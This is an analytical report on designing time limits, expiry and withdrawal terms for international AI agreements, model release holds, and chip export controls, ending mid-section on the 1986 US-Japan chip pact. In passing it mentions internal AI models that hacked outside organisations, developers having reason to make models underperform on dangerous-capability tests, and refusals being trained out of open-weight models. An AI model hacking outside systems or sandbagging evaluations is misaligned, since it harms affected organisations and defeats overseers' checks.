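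The parties could also agree to relax the limits once they had created a joint global AI project. Companies race partly because each expects the others to overtake it if it slows down, and a single project could spend more on safety without that risk. Everyone outside the project would stay under the cap. The project would still need rules for when to proceed, though it would be a better setting for making that decision. It would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any single member state. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

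### The recommendation, and how one party could block it

Finke proposes deferring the conditions, on the model of ozone diplomacy, in which governments agreed on a framework and research in 1985 and on binding limits two years later. Because AI is developing much faster, Finke would put the limits in force immediately and postpone only the terms for relaxing them. The parties could then see how safety research progresses under a cap before deciding what to require of it.

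The recommended agreement runs for five years. During that time the parties establish the organisation, which proposes conditions for relaxing the agreement and later decides whether they have been met. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social developments. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A party can withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

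Suppose that in the fifth year every party but one accepts the proposed conditions, and the one that refuses also opposes the two-year extension. Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years" and that the parties "may agree" to extend it, so on the natural reading the cap would lapse. A government that no longer wants the limits could therefore end them by continuing to refuse, without withdrawing or breaking any rule. Under MIRI's draft, the same deadlock would keep the limits in place.

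A party can also use the threat of refusal in bargaining. Because some governments will worry about AI more than others, Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions, so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict. But the governments that worry most would probably accept a lax condition over no cap at all, which gives the least worried party more bargaining power. Finke's approval rule therefore protects better against strict conditions than against lax ones.

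Even a government with no wish to race could hesitate to accept the conditions, because accepting would replace a known expiry date with limits of unknown length. Once the parties accept, the cap presumably stays until the organisation finds that the conditions have been met, and Finke gives this second phase no end date.

Finke proposes one remedy, letting a designated subset of the parties approve the conditions. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 governments, so removing the smaller ones' vetoes would help. The remedy does much less about the United States and China. If both are in the subset, either can still block the conditions. If one is left out, it must accept conditions it rejected or try to leave the agreement.

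We can't tell from Finke's table whether this is the best design. Accuracy is the criterion Finke ranks highest, but of the recommendation's three parts, the time limit and withdrawal score low on it and deferral is marked not applicable. All the accuracy has to come from the conditions, which nobody has written yet. If the organisation fails to produce acceptable conditions, the agreement will be only a five-year time limit with a build-up at the end.

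### Where the four months come from

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a non-party that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough for the parties to free themselves in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that a run at the cap needs about as much computing power as one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. According to Epoch AI's figures, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months, which is the figure Finke uses.

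The notice period is short enough if the party discovers the outsider's construction at once. If it gives notice on the day construction starts, its duties end about when a four-month build is finished, and the outsider still has to carry out its training run. If the party discovers the site two months late, it remains bound for two months after the build is finished. A twelve-month build would allow an eight-month delay in discovery.

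Finke points out that reliable monitoring of computing power could give the parties earlier warning, and that construction may get faster, especially if the agreement restricts smaller data centres. Both would change how long the notice period should be. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements, so it is short but not unusual.

The calculation covers only the departing party's needs. The remaining parties want time to respond, and four months gives them little. If China gave notice, the United States would have to decide quickly whether to give its own, and the agreement could end within six months. MIRI's twelve-month notice period protects the remaining parties better, but it holds a departing government to the cap while an outsider catches up.

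The only other barrier to withdrawal is the requirement of extraordinary events, and Finke does not say what happens if the other parties reject a state's reasons. A government willing to accept the damage to its reputation is in effect committed for only four months. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, citing the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and disputes over withdrawal from later arms treaties. The naval treaty is weak support, since Finke reports in an appendix that several parties violated it.

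### Limits that depend on audits

Finke also mentions restricting AI systems by what they can do, such as replicating themselves or carrying out serious cyberattacks unaided. These limits might never need relaxing, because they would apply only to dangerous systems. However, it is difficult to define the capabilities in a way that nobody can game.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a related approach, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The idea goes back to a 2024 article in *Time*, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. The treaty would need both the United States and China as parties, and would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It has no end date. A compute threshold determines which models need scrutiny, and the results determine whether development may continue.

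National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues don't give a number. In the proposals they review, regulation starts at between $10^{21}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If an institute concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

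This treaty pauses individual models and has no global cap that must expire or rise, so developers can't wait for the limits to expire and no government can end them by blocking a renewal. Whether a model is paused depends on the audits. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science, and they quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Yet their treaty requires the institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Depending on how strictly an institute interprets this, it might pause every model above the threshold or none.

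The institutes would also be judging their own countries' companies. Governments are unlikely to let foreign testers examine the inner workings of their best models, so Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would need to recognise one another's results. When they wrote, China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The treaty has no procedure for when the American institute clears a model that its Chinese counterpart considers dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international inspectorate might reduce suspicion, but the states would remain responsible for enforcing any pause.

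### Other proposals with a date

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research organisation Forethought labels work in progress, includes a draft treaty with a deadline that depends partly on events. Nine countries would found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap.

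Non-members could be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the same threshold and did not attack members. They would receive part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

The treaty is explicitly interim. Its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, and an expert committee can decide whether AGI has arrived. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains the precedent. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, quickly reached interim agreements that favoured the United States, in return for a commitment to renegotiate. Talks on the definitive agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973.

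The draft has no provision for the members missing the deadline. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and amending the treaty takes two-thirds, so the other members could not change it without American consent. The United States would have little reason to give up an interim arrangement that favours it. By the deadline, AGI might also have existed for five years, and the members could already have made the most important decisions.

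Forethought has also proposed a much shorter pause. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier development for one month once an expert panel decided that AI had begun to accelerate technological progress dramatically. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would spend the month drafting treaties and could extend the pause if it needed more time. Finke assumes that the United States has a seven-month lead, so it could pause alone for a month without losing first place. Finke's own five-year pause is more than eight times as long as that lead and makes sense only if China stops too. However, a month is very little time to negotiate even one treaty.

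The year in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a target for when superintelligence arrives, not the expiry date of an agreement. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance slowly and openly, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Governments could pursue the target through a single treaty that expired in 2040 or through a series of short agreements. These options would give a reluctant party very different opportunities to leave.

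## Time limits on model release

Most of the drafts described so far limit training. Governments could instead let developers train any model but delay its public release. In autumn 2026, two groups of governments signed texts on how developers should test frontier models and report their dangers. Neither group set a waiting period, but the texts give some idea of how much these governments were ready to ask of developers.

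### The leaders' call and the Paris text

Twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September. They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

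Asking companies for mandatory testing is a little odd, since a company can drop a rule it made for itself. The leaders do not say how long testing should last, or whether a developer may release a model that fails. Their text has no term, review date or sanction. It is not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out.

The signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A release delay agreed only by these signatories would therefore not bind the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic,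 Google or Moonshot AI.

On 9 November French President Macron brought together about fifty participants, many by video, and the meeting ended with the signing of the "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the commitments, based on a communiqué from the president's office. Developers promise to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help independent experts evaluate them, and to create ways of shutting them down. The signatories will also develop a common framework for evaluation, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and publish the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm.

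Nothing in that list requires the evaluation to come before release, so a company could give outside experts access a month after launch and still keep its promise.

Accounts differ on who signed. Seven companies attended the meeting, but NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists ten corporate signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had been represented on the September call. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after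 the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, Libnanews (2026) reported.

Britain took part but is not on the list either, though its prime minister wants to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027. Bessent attended for the United States. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

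Libnanews noted that the Élysée's communiqué gives no timetable for carrying out the promises and no sanctions for breaking them. The commitments it lists also have no end date or review date. The Canadian statement says the declaration will continue to be updated, but that may refer only to the list of names. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about enforcement, but a shared test format would still help governments that later wanted to delay releases until testing was complete, because they would need to agree on what complete testing involves.

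### Why a lapse matters more for release

If a training cap lapses by mistake, the parties can reimpose it, and a one-week gap would be of little use to a developer whose training run takes three months. But if a limit on release lapsed for a week, a company could publish the weights of a finished model, and no later agreement would remove the copies from other people's computers.

Hosted models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, are easier to withdraw than models with published weights. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June to comply with the American restriction on foreign access, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that access returned after several weeks. No government could have had Kimi K3 withdrawn once Moonshot AI had published its weights. The shutdown promise in the Paris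 text has the same limit, because Mistral AI has published the weights of many of its models and can switch off its own service but not other people's copies.

A careful agreement would treat hosted access and the publication of weights separately. It could, for example, let a developer offer a model through its own servers after two months and publish the weights after six. If users discovered a dangerous capability during the four months between, the developer could still withdraw the model. Users would keep what they had already learned from it, including any flaws they had found in other people's software.

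### One date for all models, or a separate hold for each

A calendar moratorium bars developers in the party states from releasing any model above a certain capability until a fixed date. With a per-model hold, developers must wait for a fixed period after each model's testing is complete before they release it.

Suppose a moratorium lasts twelve months and three developers complete testing in months 2, 7 and 11. All three models can come out in month 12, after waits of ten, five and one months. The newest model, which is probably the strongest, gets the shortest wait, and the people defending computer systems have to cope with all three at once. If each model were instead held for six months after its testing ended, the releases would come in months 8, 13 and 17.

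The moratorium is simpler to run than per-model holds because nobody has to decide when testing is complete. Under per-model holds, a great deal of money would depend on that decision, so a developer would want to declare its tests finished early. A testing body that answered to a rival government could keep asking for more tests. The parties would need to agree on a common list of tests, a deadline for the testers, and what happens if the testers miss it.

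The states would also have to define what counts as a new model. If every monthly update started another six-month hold, developers could not quickly fix safety problems. But if updates never started a new hold, a developer could get a weak model through the first hold and then upgrade it into a strong one. The states could require a new hold only when an update raised the model's score on agreed dangerous-capability tests by more than a set amount, though this would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on those tests.

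The agreement's term is separate from the length of each hold. If a five-year agreement with six-month holds expired, the default rule in article 70 of the Vienna Convention would free the parties from their obligation to enforce any holds still running. Up to six months' worth of finished models could then come out on the same day. The parties could prevent this by agreeing that any hold already under way will run its full length.

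Both designs leave developers free to use an unreleased model internally. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked outside organisations were internal, so a ban on public release would not have stopped them. A long hold might increase this danger, because a company's strongest model would be available only to its own staff and agents for longer. Governments would need separate rules for internal use.

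### When outsiders catch up before the hold ends

Suppose the parties delay the release of each model by six months, and developers in non-party countries match it four months into the delay and release their version immediately. The delay keeps the capability from the public for those four months. After that, an attacker can get it from the non-party developers, so the last two months add no safety. During those two months, the parties' companies lose customers to a product they could already have been competing with.

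The commercial cost begins earlier. Suppose the parties' developers have a new and better model ready every six months, and outsiders always match it after four. Once this pattern is established, each six-month cycle has the following results.

| Length of hold | Time before the public can get the capability | Months when parties' companies offer the best model | Months when outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
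| None | None | 4 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 | 0 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0 | 2 |

In the remaining months, the two sides' public models are equally good. A four-month hold provides all the protection available in this example, but the parties' companies give up their entire public lead. A government that cares about that lead might prefer a three-month hold.

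The example assumes that the outsiders' model is as easy to misuse as the held one would be. The parties' hold could still protect people in the fifth and sixth months if outsiders offered their model only as a hosted service with strong safeguards, but almost certainly not if they published the weights.

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models is a rough guide to how long non-party developers might need to catch up. Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If those lags applied to non-party developers, they would catch up about two months before a six-month hold ended on Epoch's estimate. On the Institute's range, they could catch up anywhere from two months before the hold ended to one month after.

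Neither figure measures how far non-parties lag behind the frontier. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the agreement could cover them if China joined. A closed-model developer in a country outside the agreement might be closer to the frontier than any open-weight developer. A lag in test scores also doesn't show when a criminal group will be able to use a model in a real attack, because that also depends on cost and skill.

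The lag could change once the parties began holding models back. Developers can train a model partly on a stronger model's answers, and they would have less opportunity to do this if the stronger model were not public, which would lengthen the lag. But customers who moved to the outsiders would help fund their next training run, which could shorten it. Governments should therefore treat four months as a starting estimate and measure the lag again after the first few holds.

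### What defenders can do with the time

In a restricted release, selected users have access to a model while its wider release is on hold. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview during the nine weeks before it released Claude Fable 5. Global News reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it responsible to work with defenders first because this gave the people protecting critical systems "a head start".

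A software company with early access can search its own code for flaws, confirm them, write repairs and send them to customers. Customers then have to install the repairs, which may take a hospital or power company longer than nine weeks. If nobody outside the developer had access during the hold, attackers would get the model later but most of the flaws would still be there.

OpenAI divided access by capability when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities. This costs a company much less than holding back the whole model, because it can sell most of the model's capabilities from the start. In the example above, the parties' companies would keep much of their lead. But the method depends on determined users being unable to get around the refusals, and it does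 not suit open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

Fortune reported that during the summer US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because of the capabilities they found. The delay resembled a per-model hold but had no published length, and Fortune described the government's restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. A fixed period would at least let companies and foreign customers plan.

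### Who is left out

The American restriction in June applied even to people from allied countries. Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the danger but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to AP. The G7 governments then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" (countries or companies) access to advanced American models for cyber defence (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

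Such a scheme would leave out most countries, small software firms and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, unless it deliberately included them. They would still get some of the benefit, because when a large company fixes its operating system, users everywhere can install the fix. But a tax office in a country without access may run software that nobody else uses, and nobody with early access would have a reason to check it. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts organisations that are slow to install it at greater risk.

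The September leaders asked for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". This would help a government understand how dangerous a model is, but would not let it use the model to search its own systems. Parties to a release agreement could do more by reserving some early access for critical services in non-party countries, or by having a trusted body scan those countries' systems. Each extra user makes a leak more likely, so giving everyone access would in practice end the hold.

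Excluded governments can also build their own models. Macron said in June that France would increase funding for its AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. At a summit in Paris on 2 December, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe therefore had to invest where dependence was riskiest. At the same summit, Mistral AI and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML promised to develop European computing capacity for frontier models, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). If countries shut out of early access became strong developers and stayed outside the agreement, they could match held models sooner, leaving defenders less time.

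## Chip controls in 2025 and 2026: a short truce and a coalition without an end date

Governments already bargain over the physical inputs to frontier AI, mainly advanced chips and the minerals and machines used to make them. The United States and China have a trade truce that covers some of these inputs, and they have moved its expiry date once. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains whose members have signed two declarations with no end date.

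The truce shows what happens when governments extend a deal a few months at a time, but it has only two parties, so it can't show how a larger group would settle its differences. Renewal is opt-in, so each additional party would be another government that had to act before the deal expired.

### A one-year truce

The present truce replaced one that failed, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the earlier truce, in June 2025, China promised to license exports of rare earths, metals that chip, car and arms manufacturers need. In return the United States lifted new controls on chip-design software and other goods, allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and at least implicitly promised not to issue new export controls on China.

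That lasted about three months. On 29 September the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the Affiliates Rule. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain goods, and a listed company could avoid this requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new rule, any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies counts as listed too (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*, 2025). Two weeks later China announced rare-earth controls that also applied to goods made in other countries from Chinese materials.

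After talks in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, each government suspended its new rules for a year. According to CSIS, China suspended the parts of its regime that covered foreign goods with more than a small share of Chinese content and foreign goods made with Chinese technology, along with an ownership rule much like the American one. China also suspended a 24 per cent tariff on American goods, but kept a 10 per cent tariff in force. It suspended port fees on US-linked ships and sanctions on five US-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean as well.

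The two governments carried out the truce through their own regulations. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule until 10 November 2026. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) correctly treated the rule's return as the default and told exporters that they would have to change their customer checks when it came back.

### Two more months

Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. The extension was shorter than either government had first wanted. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington had initially considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg. The two sides probably chose a close deadline to keep negotiations going, because Bessent hoped to replace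 "a series of smaller things" with a bigger deal, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him. He did not promise to finish the bigger deal by January and said Washington was also open to continuing the existing deal.

The American government used the approaching deadline to complain about China's compliance. Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products. American officials also complained of delays in rare-earth shipments. These are one side's claims, but they show which promises lead to disputes. Anyone can check whether China has officially suspended a rule, but it is harder to tell whether a slow export licence is ordinary bureaucracy or deliberate pressure.

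Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University and used to advise China's foreign ministry, was relaxed about the short extension. He told Bloomberg that the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would keep asking for them. If he is right, frequent renewals favour the side whose leverage lasts longer, since it can repeat its threat at each deadline.

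China announced its side of the two-month extension on 9 November, and it took effect the next day, when the truce would otherwise have expired. Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reported that, according to China's customs tariff commission, this would support a relatively stable and predictable environment for business. But two months gives little predictability to companies that need American export licences. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 per cent said that reviews of their licences had taken more than 180 days on average. If one of these companies applied on the first day of the extension, it could expect an answer about four months after the truce had expired.

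In the November announcement, the commission also warned that it would adjust its own tariffs in response to whatever the United States did, according to Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). American courts had struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, and his government had said repeatedly that it meant to replace them with tariffs under another law, Section 301. A short renewal gave China a chance to reconsider the bargain after the courts had changed what the United States was offering. The two governments had also proposed tariff cuts covering $60 billion of goods but had not finalised them.

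Some effects of the restrictions outlast any truce. The 2025 American controls on chip-design software lasted only a few weeks, but CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to Chinese software makers and stayed just as determined after the controls ended. Something similar may be happening with chips. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thinks they are many years behind.

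### Pax Silica has members but few rules

Seven countries signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

Joining seems to require little more than an American welcome and a signature. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the first summit without signing, as KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported, but by June The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed both as members. The European Commission signed for the EU that month, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The declaration sets no conditions for joining and does not say who decides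 on it. Bean notes that critics have called the membership inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are not members.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is worded generally and sets no quantities or deadlines, so it would be difficult to show that a member had broken its commitments. The signatories "encourage" partnerships on everything from mineral refining to frontier models, intend to cooperate against dumping and overcapacity, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. Published copies of the text differ. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a sentence recalling President Trump's call for "enduring economic alliances", but the copy on a Lithuanian government website does not.

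On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A News reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

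The ten governments agreed on two categories of things they want to protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and would give "hostile actors" who acquired them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, energy systems and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on. The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor", but the text does not require any of them to block a particular sale or defend another member's port.

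They also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five. Two would cover policies that favour innovation and ways to get important industries to use AI. The others would work on making AI secure and resilient, on cooperation between members' supply chains, and on "safe harbors" and security hubs for those chains. Any obligations with practical consequences would presumably have to come from these groups.

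Neither declaration has a term, a review date or a withdrawal clause. Both appear to be political declarations rather than treaties, so the twelve months' notice in article 56 of the Vienna Convention would not apply, and a government could stop cooperating without notice. The members have no deadline for deciding whether to continue, so they avoid the bargaining that surrounds the truce, but the coalition could become inactive without anyone formally ending it.

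Bean expects the coalition's durability to depend on what members gain from it. In the months after the June summit, he found few tangible results, among them a training initiative with Stanford University and a pilot project for shipping through Panama. He wanted firm investments or mineral purchase agreements by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026.

The Panama project, called Pax Pass, is a small example of how non-parties might be treated. Helberg described it as pre-approved, faster processing for "Pax partners" that ship AI goods through the country, so the same goods from a non-party could take longer. But the second phase is due to include some countries that had not joined, such as Indonesia, so the United States can also extend benefits to non-members.

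### The chip rule released the next day

On 16 November, a day after the signing in San Francisco, BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not freely import the best American chips but could rent them in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. The rule took effect on 19 November and applies to data centres worldwide.

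A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 750 of them would take about 16 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft, and more than four years to reach $10^{26}$. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a modest model without triggering the rule, but probably not a frontier one.

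The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It also covers a middleman who trains a model for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume they are customers the rule covers. Chips already installed can come under the rule when their use changes. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

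BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. About 40 countries already needed such licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

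None of the five countries agreed to these terms, but the rule binds anyone who handles the American technology. When BIS reviews applications, it will consider the quality of a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A non-party could therefore improve its access by enforcing American policy, without joining a coalition. A country that tolerated evasion could face import restrictions.

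Singapore's case is the most awkward. It was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Sunday, and BIS named it as a diversion risk the next day. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for pre-approved entities, and that Israeli chip designers without prior approval will see immediate disruption. These decisions affect three of the ten signatories. The United States may have good reasons for each one, since smugglers can operate in a country whose government is a sincere partner. But joining the coalition did not give these countries the secure access to chips that might have been their main reason for joining.

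The rule may also complicate the truce. CSIS wrote earlier in 2026 that the United States had in effect paused all export control actions affecting China since Busan. The new rule ended that pause six days after the two-month extension began. It doesn't change the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, so whether it breaks the truce depends on whether the truce still included the implicit promise of June 2025 to issue no new controls. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, nine days after the truce expires, so China could ask for changes to the rule as a condition of the next extension.

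### The quotas that BIS never enforced

The November rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier attempt to decide how many chips each country could have. The Biden administration had published it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and it put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under arms embargoes were largely shut out. Most of the world was in the middle tier, which limited how much computing power each country could import.

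Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month BIS said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Because the limits never took effect, nobody can say how well they would have worked or how much they would have held back middle-tier countries.

Under the quotas, governments would at least have had a number to plan with. Case-by-case review under the November rule may be more generous, but governments can't know that in advance.

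### Who counts as excluded

China objected to the San Francisco Declaration the day after the signing. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings". The State Department had answered this kind of complaint when the United States launched Pax Silica, saying the initiative was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies" and not to isolate any one country (VOA, 2026).

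The text of both declarations partly supports the American position, since neither names China or forbids members to trade with it. But the members promise to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology, and one of the American rules was written largely to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. A Chinese company could therefore still lose the computing power it rents in Malaysia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

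China's own conduct weakens its objection. Its 2025 rare-earth controls applied to every country, although its dispute was with the United States. In January 2026, two months into the truce, it imposed separate export controls on Japan. Public data that CSIS cites suggest that Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent over the next two months, and rare-earth shipments by 78 per cent. The truce did not protect Japan, which was not a party to it. Japan had joined Pax Silica a month before the controls, but the declaration did not commit the other members to respond.

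## The US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986 and its effect on other countries

In 2026 Japan was outside a bargain between two larger powers over chipmaking materials. In 1986 it had signed a chip agreement with the United States, and countries outside that agreement bore some of the cost. The agreement had a five-year term and was renewed, and non-parties brought a legal challenge against it.

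### A dispute over memory chips

The dispute was over two kinds of memory chip, DRAMs, which hold a computer's data while it is running, and EPROMs, which keep their contents until they are erased. DRAMs from different makers are almost interchangeable, and they cost little to produce once a company has paid for the research and the factory. Irwin explains in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) that this tempts companies to undercut one another in a slump. When sales fell in 1985, American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad for less than a "fair value".

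The US Commerce Department calculated fair value from estimated costs plus a profit of at least 8 per cent. A company with costs of $2.00 a chip could therefore be dumping at $2.10 while still making a profit. In March 1986 the department announced preliminary dumping margins of up to 188 per cent on EPROMs and 109 per cent on the newer DRAMs. The American industry had also complained that Japan's own market was closed to foreign chips. With final rulings due within days, the two governments reached an agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July.

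Japan had offered to set a minimum price on sales to the United States alone. American chipmakers refused because this would have made their country a "high-price island". American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign competitors, and Japanese companies would have sold their surplus cheaply in other countries, where American chipmakers also sold chips. To protect the American industry, the minimum price had to apply to sales in countries that had not agreed to it.

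### What the two governments promised

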